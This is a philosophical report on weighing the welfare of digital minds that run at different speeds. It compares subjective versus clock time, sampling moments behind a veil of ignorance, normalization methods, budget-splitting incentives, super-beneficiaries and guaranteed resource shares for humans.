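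It is easy to lose track of whether a figure already includes speed. In *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience*, Mogensen notes that Schukraft's research encouraged Rethink Priorities to use flicker fusion when assigning moral weights. The pied flycatcher's flicker-fusion frequency is about 2.4 times the human one. Multiplying a clock hour of its pain by a weight of 2.4 counts speed once. Converting the hour to 2.4 subjective hours and then applying the weight makes the pain count for about 5.8 times as much as a human's. (This calculation is only an illustration of the error.)

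Changing two of the ratios can be consistent. Someone could believe that welfare consists of pleasant feelings while moral status depends on autonomy. If Quick were more autonomous than Slow, that person could give Quick a higher weight as well as a longer life. They would need a separate reason for each factor, so Quick's speed can't justify both.

### Drawing people, moments or computations

The idea of drawing moments instead of people comes from work on what you should believe when you don't know who you are or what time it is. In *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom proposes that you reason as if your present moment were a random sample from all the moments in its reference class, meaning those relevantly like it.

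He illustrates this with Mr. Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists, who spends two hours in Room 1 and one hour in Room 2 and can't remember how long he has been anywhere. At each moment, Mr. Amnesiac should think there is a two-thirds chance that he is in Room 1. The same holds if two different forgetful observers occupy the rooms, one in Room 1 for two hours and the other in Room 2 for one hour. The length of a moment doesn't matter as long as all moments are the same length.

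Bostrom suggests that observer-moments should be equal in length when measured in subjective time. So if the same mind runs on two computers, the one with the faster clock rate produces more observer-moments per second. He adds that nothing else in his argument depends on this suggestion.

Betting doesn't settle the matter either. To support the two-thirds figure, Bostrom imagines that someone asks the observers every five minutes to bet on which room they are in, then works out the odds at which they would break even overall. Now put Slow in one dark room and Quick in another for an hour, and suppose that neither knows which mind it is. If the offers come every five minutes by the wall clock, each mind gets 12, and even odds are fair. If they come every five subjective minutes, Slow gets 12 and Quick gets 12,000, so the fair odds are 1000 to 1. Whoever chooses the schedule has already chosen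 how to measure time. (Bostrom doesn't apply the bets to minds of different speeds.)

His rule concerns belief, while Harsanyi's observer is a device for making moral judgements. But the observer also has to draw something at random, and the options for what to draw correspond to different views of what a person is. The table assumes that Slow and Quick emulate the same brain and that both weights are 1. An observer who draws a moment or a unit of computation receives only the mind's welfare at that point.

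| What the observer draws | Chance of Slow to Quick | Influence of Slow to Quick | Supporting view of what you are |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1000 in subjective time, 1 : 1 in clock time | One individual who lasts a whole life |
| A subjective moment | 1 : 1000 | 1 : 1000 | A brief slice of experience |
| A clock moment | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | A physical stage of a brain or computer |
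| A unit of computation | 1 : 1000 | 1 : 1000 | The running of a program |

The first row fits the ordinary view that you remain the same individual from when you begin to exist until you die. On that view, the observer still needs a separate argument about time.

Sampling computations gives the same answer as sampling subjective moments only because the two minds run the same program. A mind with a thousand times as many neurons would also be a thousand times more likely to be sampled, even if it ran at human speed. An emulation that modelled the chemistry inside each neuron would be more likely to be sampled than a simpler one with the same thoughts, because it would perform many more operations. It's also hard to see how the observer could be a single multiplication, which presumably feels like nothing. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that thoughts might be more fundamental to sample than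 moments. Sampling thoughts would avoid the problem with multiplication, but we would have to say where one thought ends and another begins.

The same footnote raises the question of whether clearer or more intense moments should be more likely to be selected. Whatever the answer is for belief, a moral observer would count intensity twice by treating a pain that is twice as intense as both twice as bad and twice as likely.

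### A veil over slices of experience

Some people think the continuing self is an illusion created by memory, and that each of us is a succession of brief experiences. Some supporters of this view call it empty individualism. One proposal based on it applies the veil of ignorance to slices of experience. The observer imagines being an unknown slice, which lasts about as long as a sentient being needs to register an experience. For simplicity, the proposal sets this at one second.

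For humans, the definition and the figure roughly agree, but Quick would need only about a thousandth of a second to register the same experience. Quick gets a thousand times as many slices as Slow if we follow the definition, but the same number if we cut both lives into clock seconds. So we can believe that people are slices and still not know which measure of time to use.

The proposal was meant to change how we think about suffering. One example is a choice between a neutral day and a day on the beach that has a one in 100 million chance of ending in depression. In terms of frequencies, the choice is between 100 million neutral days and 100 million beach days, one of which ends in misery. A person who lived through all the beach days might think the misery was worth it. But the miserable slices of that person's life don't enjoy the other days, and choosing the neutral days for their sake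 seems defensible.

An observer who simply maximises expected welfare won't be moved by this, because the total is the same however we divide the lives. Dividing them does matter to a cautious observer. Take the earlier observer who applies a square root to whatever they receive, so that Quick's year counts for only about 32 times Slow's when they draw whole people. If they draw moments, each moment has a welfare of 1, and the square root of 1 is still 1. Quick's year counts a thousand times as much, because the caution applies to how good each moment is and leaves the number of moments alone. So an observer's caution protects slow minds only if the observer draws people. (The proposal itself doesn't discuss speed.)

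Another difference appears when someone can change a mind's speed. An observer who draws moments is calculating the average welfare of a moment, which is

(s_Slow × r_Slow + s_Quick × r_Quick) / (s_Slow + s_Quick)

where *r* is the welfare rate per subjective year. As long as the speeds stay fixed, the bottom of the fraction is constant, and the average ranks outcomes in the same order as the total.

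Suppose Slow's rate is 1 and Quick's is 2. The average is 2001/1001, or almost 2. If Slow moves to faster hardware and also runs at *s* = 1000, the average falls to 3000/2000, or 1.5. The observer would then oppose giving Slow 999 additional good years merely because they are less good than Quick's. An observer with an equal chance of being each person, who counts lifetime welfare in subjective time, would see an improvement from 1000.5 to 1500. Average views of population have a similar problem when people can add lives, but here the number of minds stays the same. Multiplying the average by the number of moments would fix the problem, but it would also turn the average back into a total, so the random draw would no longer play any role.

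### Nobody is behind the veil

A familiar objection to all these lotteries is that nobody takes part in them. Slow could never have been Quick, so no one has an even chance of being Quick, or a chance of 1000/1001. The objection also applies to the observer's values, because we can't ask what a being with no personality or history would want, and if we supply it with values, they will tend to be our own.

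The usual reply is that the veil is only a way of being impartial. We can imagine what each life would be like and refuse to favour our own without believing that anyone could have lived either. Mongin's reconstruction of Harsanyi's theorem requires only this, because it works with rankings of imagined positions.

The reply seems right, but if it is, the lottery can't settle the question about speed. If the chances are only a model of impartiality, they aren't facts about how likely anyone is to be Quick. We could give each person an equal chance, to model impartiality between people, or give each subjective moment an equal chance, to model impartiality between moments. We have to decide which kind of impartiality we owe before we can set the chances.

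Drawing moments at random is hard to understand if we take it literally. In a mailing-list discussion titled *consciousness based on information or computation?*, Finney (1999) tried to think of his present self as a random sample from all moments of experience. He found himself imagining a consciousness that spends an instant in Hal Finney, jumps to a slave in ancient Rome and then visits an alien, and he couldn't make sense of it. He also considered what would happen if someone made many copies of his brain state at one instant. That might make the instant more likely to be drawn, and he asked whether he would notice himself spending longer in it.

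Someone who thinks we are slices can answer that nothing jumps, because no slice lasts long enough to jump. Each slice is aware only of itself and the memories it contains. By the same reasoning, Quick would never notice that its moments came up a thousand times as often as Slow's. The chances make no difference to what any mind experiences, so if they matter morally, it must be for some other reason.

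### Giving some observers more measure

So far, all moments of the same kind have had the same chance of being the one you find yourself in. Some writers give each moment a quantity called measure, which is meant to represent how much of it exists. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, for instance, every possible result of a measurement occurs on some branch of reality, and the branches differ in measure. A branch's measure is a natural choice for the chance of finding yourself there, and perhaps also for how much the welfare of the people there matters.

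Bostrom and Shulman's list of ways the quantity of experience might vary includes both quantum amplitude and the weights that some theories give to observer-moments. It lists duration separately, and their definition of duration already includes speed. If speed also raised a moment's weight, someone who used the whole list could count speed twice without noticing.

The measure that has the most to do with speed comes from computer science. The Kolmogorov complexity of something, *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. Finney (2005), in *Observer-Moments vs Observers*, gives a moment of experience the measure

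1/2^*K*

so that each extra bit halves it. Building on a proposal by the computer engineer Wei Dai, he divides the program into two parts. One part generates a universe, and the other finds the moment within it. Bigger and slower versions of a moment have more measure because they are easier to find.

In a simple case, a program finds an event that lasts one second by specifying which second it occupies. An event that lasts a thousandth of a second could be in a thousand times as many places, so specifying the right one takes about ten more bits. That reduces the event's measure by a factor of 2¹⁰, or roughly a thousand.

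Each of Quick's moments therefore has about a thousandth of the measure of one of Slow's. But Quick has a thousand times as many moments in a calendar year, so their total measure is about the same. Someone who used measure as moral importance would give Slow and Quick equal influence, just as if they had counted by the clock. (The derivation applies Finney's rule to minds of the same size, and he doesn't make it.)

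Finney later added that a moment has more measure if it leaves an "echo", such as when someone remembers it. He hoped this would reconcile caring about each moment with caring about how people remember their lives. It might also give Quick's moments more measure, since Quick has a thousand subjective years in which to remember a good morning, while Slow has one. But he didn't know how much measure a memory would add, and thought we would need a good theory of consciousness to find out.

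Yttrium's post *Weighting the probability of being a mind* gives a different reason for unequal chances. Suppose a computer's wires and components are sliced lengthwise, so that each half carries half the current and performs the same computation. If two separate computers make an experience twice as likely as one, the chance should change at some point as the halves move apart, but no distance seems special. The post avoids this problem by making the chance proportional to the amount of matter doing the computing, which doesn't change when the halves separate.

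One commenter replied that the time a computation takes should then count too, which would make slower minds more likely. The effect depends on how the fast mind gets its speed. If Quick uses the same amount of matter as Slow but has faster circuits, each of its moments occupies that matter for a thousandth of the time, so over a calendar year you are equally likely to be either mind. If Quick instead has a thousand times as many circuits, as Hanson expects, you are a thousand times more likely to be Quick. Two emulations with identical thoughts at identical speeds could therefore have very different chances because they are engineered differently. It is also unclear how much matter to count when a 100-kilogram computer uses one kilogram to run a mind and the rest to play solitaire.

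One contributor to *consciousness based on information or computation?* (1999) rejected all such differences. On this view, it matters only whether a program is run at all, not how many times, how fast or on what medium. Simone's life would count the same at every speed. Quick would still have more influence than Slow in a calendar year if it got through a thousand times as many different experiences, but repeating one pleasant minute would add nothing. Dai objected that if everything exists, every experience would then have the same measure, so there could be only finitely many of them, since infinitely many equal shares can't add up to one. The contributor answered that measure might vary for some reason other than the number of copies.

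### Should measure decide who matters?

Dai suggested using the same measure for both the chance of being someone and that person's moral importance. He argued that people behind a veil of ignorance would want this, since they would care most about the lives they were most likely to have. Even if you accept this, you can use the measure for only one of these purposes in each calculation. Suppose there are two possible universes with one observer each, and the second observer has twice the measure of the first. If you treat the second universe as twice as likely and its observer as twice as important, you will favour it by a factor of four. Dai warned about this error, which is the same as the third observer's.

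The chance of being someone also doesn't translate directly into moral weight. If a universe contains two similar people, you might have a half chance of being each, but each seems to matter fully, and neither would matter less if there were a third. If the number of people is fixed, we can multiply every chance by that number. Otherwise, the chances have to come from a rule that favours universes with more observers, and Bostrom rejects such a rule.

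*against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007), a message to the same kind of online discussion, separates the two uses entirely. It expresses no interest in the writer's own measure, only in the measure of the outcomes the writer cares about. It attributes the appeal of treating them alike to our inability to copy minds so far, which has meant that the two always rose and fell together. Speed could separate them too. Slow should decide whether Quick gets a painkiller by how much pain the decision would prevent, regardless of Slow's own chance of being Quick.

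Computing speed affects moral importance through Finney's measure only if the shortest program that finds a mind locates it by its position in time. A program might instead search for a distinctive pattern, and then running faster need not make the mind harder to find. Which kind of program is shorter can depend on the programming language, and nobody has shown that one language is the right one. We would also have to accept that being easy to find makes someone matter more. People could then make themselves more important by implanting a rare material that made their brains stand out from everything else in the universe.

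A choice about one's own future makes this last assumption harder to accept. Suppose a mind is about to have a good subjective year. It can run at double speed and finish the year in six months, or it can toss a coin and have the year at normal speed only if the coin lands heads. Doubling the speed adds one bit to the description of each moment, which halves the measure of the year, and the coin toss halves its expected measure. If measure is what matters, the two options are equally good. Most people would probably take the faster year without hesitation. Someone who counts welfare by clock time would disagree, but they don't need a theory of measure to do so, because they already count the faster year as six months of welfare.

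## Do weights tied to speed keep slow minds from being swamped?

Counting speed once, through subjective time, gives Quick a thousand times as much influence as Slow. Quick's interests then swamp Slow's, deciding nearly every conflict between them. Giving fast minds smaller weights would reduce this imbalance, and Harsanyi's aggregation theorem allows it, since any positive weights satisfy its assumptions. A commenter on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about how an AI could combine everyone's preferences, proposes using a small coefficient to scale down the utilities of any being whose gains would otherwise dominate the total. But someone decides how many digital minds there are as well as how fast they run, and a weight that protects Slow from one fast mind may do nothing against a thousand slow ones.

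### From a million to one down to parity

Suppose again that Slow and Quick have the same welfare rate per subjective year. If we already count welfare by subjective time, adding a weight of *s* would raise Quick's influence to a million times Slow's. That counts speed twice, so the weight would need some other justification, such as higher moral status. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman moral status a "super-patient", and they cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan's view that status depends on psychological attributes and potentials. A sped-up duplicate of Slow differs from Slow only in speed, so this view gives no clear reason to assign it a higher status.

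A weight of 1/*s* makes the two minds equal. But the weight has to change with a mind's current speed. If Quick moved to human-speed hardware and kept a weight of 1/1000, its years would count for a thousandth of Slow's even though their years were now identical. Adjusting the weight at every moment gives the same totals as adding up welfare by the clock. Someone who thinks subjective time is the right measure of welfare therefore needs to justify using this weight by something other than the amount of welfare, such as fairness.

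A square-root rule is a compromise that sets influence equal to √*s*, or about 32 for Quick. Each unit of Quick's subjective time then gets a weight of about 1/32. The cautious observer's square root gave the same figure, but it was applied to the amount of welfare in a life rather than to speed. There is no obvious principled reason to choose the square root over, say, the cube root, which would give Quick an influence of 10.

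### Giving every mind an equal say

Equal-say methods ignore speed and rescale everyone's utilities so that each individual has the same say in the total. One such method, relative utilitarianism, rescales each individual's utilities to run from 0 to 1. Karni and Weymark defend treating everyone as equally capable of welfare by quoting the economist Lionel Robbins, who thought this assumption rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration".

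In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) prefer to give each person's utilities the same variance, which is the average squared distance from their mean. They write mostly about how someone unsure which moral theory is right should weigh one against another, but they think the method is relevant to individuals too.

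Both methods make duplicates count exactly equally. If subjective time counts, each of Quick's utilities is 1000 times Slow's utility in the matching outcome. The gap between Quick's best and worst outcomes is then also 1000 times as large, and so is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Dividing each mind's utilities by its own gap or standard deviation therefore cancels the effect of speed.

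One of MacAskill and colleagues' arguments for equalising variances begins with an individual who is indifferent between all the options and so has no effect on the choice. They measure everyone else's influence by how far their utilities are from indifference. Suppose there is a single dose of a painkiller. Slow's utility is 1 if Slow gets it and 0 if Quick does, while Quick's utilities are 0 and 1000. The nearest indifferent utilities are ½ and ½ for Slow and 500 and 500 for Quick. Plotted as points, Slow's utilities are about 0.7 from indifference and Quick's about 707. Equalising these distances makes giving the dose to Slow as important as giving it to Quick. In general, using straight-line distance leads to equal variances, while measuring distance by the largest single difference leads to equal ranges. MacAskill and colleagues prefer straight-line distance but admit that this choice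 isn't obviously correct.

The two methods disagree when interests have different patterns. Suppose there are ten options, all counted equally. Five are Slow's best outcome and five its worst. Quick has one best option and one worst, and puts the other eight halfway between. Both ranges are 1, but Slow's standard deviation is 0.5 and Quick's is about 0.22. Equalising variance would therefore make Quick's stakes count about 2.2 times as much as they do when we equalise ranges. (The numbers are an illustration of a contrast that MacAskill and colleagues draw between moral theories.)

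Whether we rescale once or for each decision also matters. If we rescaled for each decision separately, Quick's choice between two songs could count as much as Slow's choice between a migraine and relief. MacAskill and colleagues prefer a single rescaling that covers every decision that might arise. They show that rescaling each time can also rank A above B, B above C and C above A. The single rescaling is harder to use, because we would need to know where each option falls among all possible options.

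MacAskill and colleagues mention an objection to their own approach, that people can be treated unfairly but theories can't. This objection doesn't apply when the method compares minds. They also mention that someone might, out of fairness, scale down a being's extremely strong preferences while accepting that they really are stronger. Giving each mind an equal say is most plausible as a fairness rule of this kind. If it were a measure of how much is at stake, it would imply that doubling all of Quick's pleasures and pains made no difference to the stakes.

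Shulman and Bostrom raise three objections to equal-say methods. A digital thermostat, if it counts as having preferences, might get as much weight as a psychologically complex mind. The methods also ignore emotion and the other signs we ordinarily use to judge how strong someone's desires are. And they may not give parties who don't care about each other a reason to cooperate, because agents with power and good alternatives get no more weight than agents with neither.

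Basing weights on bargaining power could answer the last objection, but Shulman and Bostrom think it comes dangerously close to "might makes right". It also gives no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable. And it probably wouldn't help Slow, since a mind that can do a thousand years of thinking and earning in a calendar year is likely to have the better alternatives.

Range scaling has a further problem with minds that can suffer more intensely than they can feel pleasure. A commenter on *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post by Mathers, imagines one person whose worst suffering is 20 times as intense as their greatest pleasure and another whose worst suffering is 40 times as intense. If their greatest pleasures are equally intense, that pleasure takes up 1/21 of the first person's scale and 1/41 of the second's. The second person's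 pleasure then counts about half as much, merely because they could suffer more.

People can also manipulate these methods by lying about their utilities. According to the forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, this is true of every method of this kind that respects unanimity, unless one party dictates the result. If Slow's true utilities for three outcomes are 1, 0.6 and 0, it could report 1, 0 and 0 to exaggerate how much it prefers the first outcome to the second.

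### Splitting a fixed computing budget

Changing the population is another way to manipulate the total. The post on Harsanyi's theorem notes that if an AI aggregates the preferences of a changing population, people have an incentive to create, destroy or modify others so that the sum favours them. Suppose someone owns hardware that can supply 1000 speed units, where one unit runs one mind at human speed. The owner could run Quick, ten minds at *s* = 100 or a thousand minds like Slow, for about the same cost and the same total of a thousand subjective years. The splitting test asks whether the owner gains influence by dividing this budget among more, slower minds. (The test and the calculations based on it are derivations that none of the sources makes.)

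| Influence of one mind | One at *s* = 1000 | Ten at *s* = 100 | 1000 at *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*² (subjective time and a weight of *s*) | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1000 |
| *s* (subjective time, equal weights) | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| √*s* | 32 | 100 | 1000 |
| 1 (clock time or equal say) | 1 | 10 | 1000 |

With parity per head, the owner gains a thousandfold by replacing Quick with a thousand slow minds. Under the square-root rule, the same swap still gains the owner about 32-fold. If speed counts twice, the owner gains most by combining all the hardware into one mind.

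The owner could also run minds slower than human speed. A mind running at speed *s* costs *m* a year for memory and *c* × *s* for processing. On Hanson's middle estimate, the two costs are equal at one ten-billionth of human speed. At that speed, the budget would pay for five trillion minds, each experiencing about three milliseconds a year. Under parity, they would have five trillion times Quick's influence. Under the square-root rule, the owner's total influence is greatest at this speed, because influence per unit of cost, √*s*/(*m* + *c* × *s*), is largest when *s* = *m*/*c*. The total would be 50 million, compared with about 32 for Quick alone. Memory may be much more expensive than Hanson assumes, which would make these numbers smaller, but the owner would still gain by splitting.

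To find every rule that passes the test, let I(*s*) be the influence of one mind at speed *s*. Splitting makes no difference if, for every speed *s* and every whole number *k*,

I(*ks*) = *k* × I(*s*)

Setting *s* = 1 gives I(*k*) = *k* × I(1), so a mind at *s* = 1000 must have exactly 1000 times the influence of a mind at human speed. Setting *s* = 1/*k* gives I(1/*k*) = I(1)/*k*, which covers minds slower than a human. For any fraction *p*/*q*, it follows that

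I(*p*/*q*) = *p* × I(1/*q*) = (*p*/*q*) × I(1)

Speeds that aren't fractions, such as √2, have fractions as close to them as we like. If influence changes continuously with speed, without sudden jumps, then at every speed

I(*s*) = *s* × I(1)

Only influence proportional to speed passes the test. It passes even when the owner divides the budget unevenly, because two minds running at speeds of 700 and 300 together have the same influence as one running at 1000. To make influence proportional to speed, someone who measures welfare in subjective time would give every mind the same weight, while someone who measures it in clock time would have to give each mind a weight equal to its speed, *s*.

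A defender of clock time can reasonably deny that failing the test is a fault. In their view, a thousand happy minds like Slow contain a thousand times as much welfare as Quick, so an owner who replaces Quick with them has done some good and hasn't cheated anyone. The test counts against clock time only if we already think that both uses of the hardware produce the same amount of welfare. It is a stronger objection to someone who accepts subjective time but gives fast minds smaller weights to keep them from swamping slow ones. That person agrees that the hardware supports the same amount of welfare either way, yet lets the owner multiply the hardware's influence by replacing Quick with a thousand slow minds.

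If minds have influence in proportion to their speed, a group can't swamp others through headcount alone, but it can through greater computing power. Eight million minds at *s* = 1000 would have as much influence as eight billion humans, and whoever could afford more hardware could buy more influence. Favouring Slow over Quick doesn't solve this, because the owner of the hardware can instead run a thousand minds like Slow, which together would again outweigh Slow a thousand to one.

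For votes, Shulman and Bostrom suggest a different solution, in which people who copy themselves might have to share their own voting power with the copies. Copying themselves would then gain them no voting power, even if each original person had one vote. Bostrom and Shulman also argue that if people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either change its rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. But we can't treat pain in the same way. If a thousand copies shared one person's moral importance, each copy's migraine would matter a thousandth as much as that person's, merely because of how the copy came into existence. We also couldn't divide votes or moral importance among copies without knowing when a copy is a separate mind.

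### Dividing a resource

How much Slow loses also depends on how quickly extra resources stop helping. Suppose Slow and Quick share a fixed amount of something, and each mind's welfare rate rises with the logarithm of its share, so that every doubling adds the same amount. If Slow has influence *a* and share *x*, and Quick has influence *b* and the rest, the total is

*a* × ln *x* + *b* × ln(1 − *x*)

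Moving a small amount from Quick to Slow adds benefit at the rate *a*/*x* and removes it at the rate *b*/(1 − *x*). The total is highest when these rates are equal, which gives *x* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each mind's share therefore equals its fraction of the total influence.

| Influence of one mind | Slow's share against Quick | Slow's share against 1000 minds at *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *s*² | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
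| *s* | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| √*s* | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |

With proportional influence, Slow gets 1/1001 of the resource in both cases. Parity gives it half, but only until the owner splits Quick.

If benefits are linear, so that each extra unit adds the same amount of welfare, the total is *a* × *x* + *b* × (1 − *x*), which is largest when whoever has more influence gets everything. Quick would get everything under both the square-root rule and proportional influence, so reducing its advantage from 1000 to 32 wouldn't help Slow.

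Linear benefits are unrealistic for humans but may be realistic for digital minds, which can buy more subjective life at a nearly constant price. Suppose a human with logarithmic benefits shares resources with such a mind, and each extra unit of resources adds *g* to the digital mind's welfare. The human should then keep resources only until 1/*x* = *g*, where *x* is now the amount the human keeps, not the share. If *g* = 10, the human keeps a tenth of a unit however rich the society becomes, and the rest goes to computing.

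### One enormous beneficiary or a crowd

Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary". They present the term as a less pejorative name for what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a utility monster in 1974, a being that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as that of the best-off humans, but noted that a sufficiently large population could have similar effects. Speed avoids the problem of imagining such a life, because Quick has more moments in a year than Slow, and none of them has to be better than Slow's.

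Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways that minds could attain superhuman welfare. Speed is one, and others include low living costs, more intense pleasures and preferences that are easy to satisfy. Some of the nine work only on particular theories of welfare, but because there are so many, Shulman and Bostrom think such "super-beneficiaries" will become feasible with sufficiently advanced technology. They say that a simple utilitarian, assuming everyone complied, would then have to transfer all resources to these beings and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful.

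They argue that most other moral views face a milder version of the problem. Suppose a state pays everyone an equal basic income, and digital minds multiply quickly. The payment would eventually fall below what a human needs to survive. If the state instead spent its money wherever it bought the most life, it would give a digital mind another year before it gave a human another day. Mathers replies that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments. Many states give disabled people extra benefits, and few people consider this unfair, so humans could get more because they need more. This is a reasonable reply to the basic income argument, but it doesn't help a utilitarian, who has to ask where the money does the most good.

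Mathers also accuses Shulman and Bostrom of conflating two ideas. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but the first route they list is the ability to reproduce quickly. Large numbers could explain why most future welfare belongs to digital minds, but they don't show that digital minds, individually or as a group, turn resources into welfare more efficiently than humans do. Mathers allows that Shulman and Bostrom may just have put the passage in the wrong place.

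The distinction matters for the splitting test, which treats one fast mind and a thousand slow ones as equivalent. Many people would accept that a cure for a thousand people should come before a cure for one. They might still object if Quick's headache came before equally intense headaches in 999 minds like Slow, as it would if we weighted subjective time equally. Anyone who thinks a crowd has a stronger claim than a single fast mind must give Quick less than 1000 times Slow's influence and accept that owners then gain by splitting.

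One could also argue the opposite, that influence should rise faster than speed. Some philosophers doubt that small harms to many people can add up to outweigh a great harm to one. If subjective time counts, Quick's one-hour headache is six weeks of pain for a single subject, which these philosophers might consider worse than an hour's headache for each of a thousand people. Owners would then gain influence by combining minds. So the test favors moral views on which it doesn't matter how welfare is divided between individuals.

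### Priority to the worse off

Chappell, in *Negative Utility Monsters*, sees nothing wrong in principle with one individual's interests outweighing everyone else's. He agrees with Parfit that Nozick's utility monster is hard to imagine, and doubts that giving it a very long life would make it easier. Even if people didn't age, a guaranteed fifty extra good years would seem better than a coin toss between a hundred extra years and instant death. He suggests that people can complete their most important projects within a normal lifespan, so later years add less.

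If he is right, Quick's later subjective centuries add much less than its first. A thousand slow minds could each complete their own projects over a normal lifespan, so together they would have more welfare than Quick. This conflicts with Bostrom's argument that extra years are worth more to someone who already exists, because they also satisfy that person's earlier desires.

Chappell thinks suffering is different because it has no plausible upper limit. He imagines a long-lived, unkillable being in constant agony. A resource that would relieve a human's mild suffering for a week would give this being a year's relief from torture. He finds it very plausible that all unclaimed resources should go to the being, which suggests that we don't object to Nozick's monster simply because one individual gets everything. One explanation he offers is that we give priority to the worse off, as prioritarians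 do. Nozick's monster is already doing well, while the being in agony is worse off than anyone else.

Priority to the worse off might therefore protect Slow from a happy Quick. Suppose the value of a small benefit is proportional to 1/*W*^*η*, where *W* is the recipient's lifetime welfare and *η* sets the strength of the priority. If both minds have a welfare rate of 1 per subjective year, Slow's *W* is 1 for the year and Quick's is 1000. Raising Quick's rate slightly produces 1000 times as much welfare as raising Slow's by the same amount, but each unit has only 1/1000^*η* of the value. Quick's influence relative to Slow's is

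1000 × 1/1000^*η* = 1000^(1−*η*)

With *η* = 0 this is the ordinary sum, and Quick's influence is 1000. It falls to about 32 at *η* = ½ and to 1 at *η* = 1. At *η* = 2, Slow has a thousand times as much influence as Quick. (This is a derivation and doesn't come from Chappell.)

So a strong enough priority protects Slow if we compare lifetimes. If we instead compare how well the two minds are doing at each moment, neither is worse off, so Slow gets no priority. The owner can also remove the protection by splitting Quick, because none of the resulting minds is better off than Slow.

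The effect reverses if Quick is suffering. Its year then contains a thousand years of misery, so it has more at stake than Slow and is also worse off, and priority gives its claim even more weight. Chappell mentions that Theron Pummer calls the extreme case a "Priority Monster", a being so badly off that giving it the slightest relief would justify imposing great harms on everyone else.

### A guaranteed share

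A guaranteed minimum share of resources protects slow minds without changing anyone's weight. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: give everything to humans, give everything to super-beneficiaries, or give 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. For a total utilitarian, they say, the split would be about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. Agreeing on the split in advance would reduce the risk of either extreme and hedge against moral error.

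Mathers finds the 90 per cent figure unclear and guesses that it relies on diminishing returns. It depends heavily on how quickly the returns diminish. Let *R* be humanity's resources if it had everything, measured in multiples of the amount at which human lives would be only just worth living. If welfare is logarithmic, keeping a ten-thousandth of *R* is 90 per cent as good as keeping all of it when

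ln(*R*/10,000) = 0.9 × ln *R*

which requires *R* = 10⁴⁰. If welfare instead levels off towards a maximum, following 1 − 1/*R*, an *R* of about 100,000 is enough. (Neither calculation is in the sources.) Mathers also notes that in an earlier paper Bostrom thought humans might find new, resource-intensive ways to live extremely well, in which case the returns might diminish slowly.

Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that every human should have access to a fantastically good life, that every human should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and that existing humanity should together control a substantial fraction of those resources, such as 10 per cent. They consider the case for each of these minimum guarantees weaker than the case for the one before it.

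A guarantee for a fixed group passes a version of the splitting test, because nobody outside the group can reduce its share by running more minds. A guarantee for each individual fails the test if it also covers new digital minds. Guarantees for a quadrillion minds would use up all the resources, and with Hanson's middle estimate for memory, 200 budgets of 1000 speed units could run that many minds extremely slowly. The guarantee would have to exclude new minds or limit their number, and either rule would need a justification for treating them differently from existing ones.

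Shulman and Bostrom think such an arrangement would be harder to maintain than to design. They warn that if wars, revolutions and expropriations came as often as they have in human history, but on a digital timescale, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. For example, if a society running at *s* = 1000 had one such upheaval every subjective century, a human who lived for 80 years would experience 800. They conclude that human security requires an extremely stable peace. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement, although they recognise that engineering minds to consent may itself be objectionable.

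### Is Slow wronged by losing?

A utilitarian can reply that Slow needs no protection. With equal weights in subjective time, a subjective hour of Slow's pain counts as much as a subjective hour of Quick's. Slow loses because Quick has more at stake, just as a patient with a sprained ankle waits while a doctor treats a heart attack. Bostrom and Shulman similarly say that when two people have the same moral status, it may be right to give a life-saving treatment to the younger one, who will benefit more.

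Chappell goes further and defends taking resources from people who already have them. He thinks it is defensible, though less obvious, that humanity should give up its last few years to relieve the being in agony. He says that losing his own life would be a great harm to him, but a much smaller one than centuries of torture. He suspects that people who disagree are favouring those who happen to hold the resources.

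This reply is convincing when Quick is in agony, but it also has to cover trivial complaints. Suppose Slow is in agony for an hour by the clock, while Quick has an itch that is a five-hundredth as bad at each moment. Quick's hour contains a thousand subjective hours of itching, which add up to twice Slow's agony, so Quick gets the treatment. Slow could object that no amount of itching outweighs an hour of agony. That objection is to adding up small harms, and it would apply equally to a human whose itch lasted six weeks.

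The reply also depends on subjective time being the right measure. If clock time is right, Quick's itch is only a five-hundredth as bad as Slow's agony, and treating Quick first gives Slow's suffering far too little weight. Someone who did this would wrong Slow, even if they sincerely tried to consider both minds equally.

Even if subjective time is the right measure, Slow might have a complaint against the owner. The patient with the sprained ankle waits because someone else happened to have a heart attack. But if the owner started running Quick to gain a stronger claim on the treatment, Slow could accept that Quick should now be treated first and still object that the owner had no right to create the competition.

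## How many minds are there when minds can be copied, merged or run in parallel?

An owner who wants a stronger claim on a treatment could also start a thousand copies of one mind. So far, this report has counted a thousand minds like Slow as a thousand, with a thousand subjective years between them. But if they all run the same program on the same inputs, they have the same thoughts at the same moments. Some people would say that the copies together have only one year of experience, which exists in a thousand places.

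A utilitarian sum adds one figure for each individual, so it needs a rule for counting minds that are copied, merged or run in parallel. In *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, Tomasik traces this practice of counting individuals to Jeremy Bentham's principle "each to count for one" and asks what an individual is. He argues that minds blur into one another and that a big mind can be made of smaller ones, each with its own consciousness. He finds none of the repairs he considers promising. For now he counts whichever systems stand out at each level of organisation, which he admits is makeshift.

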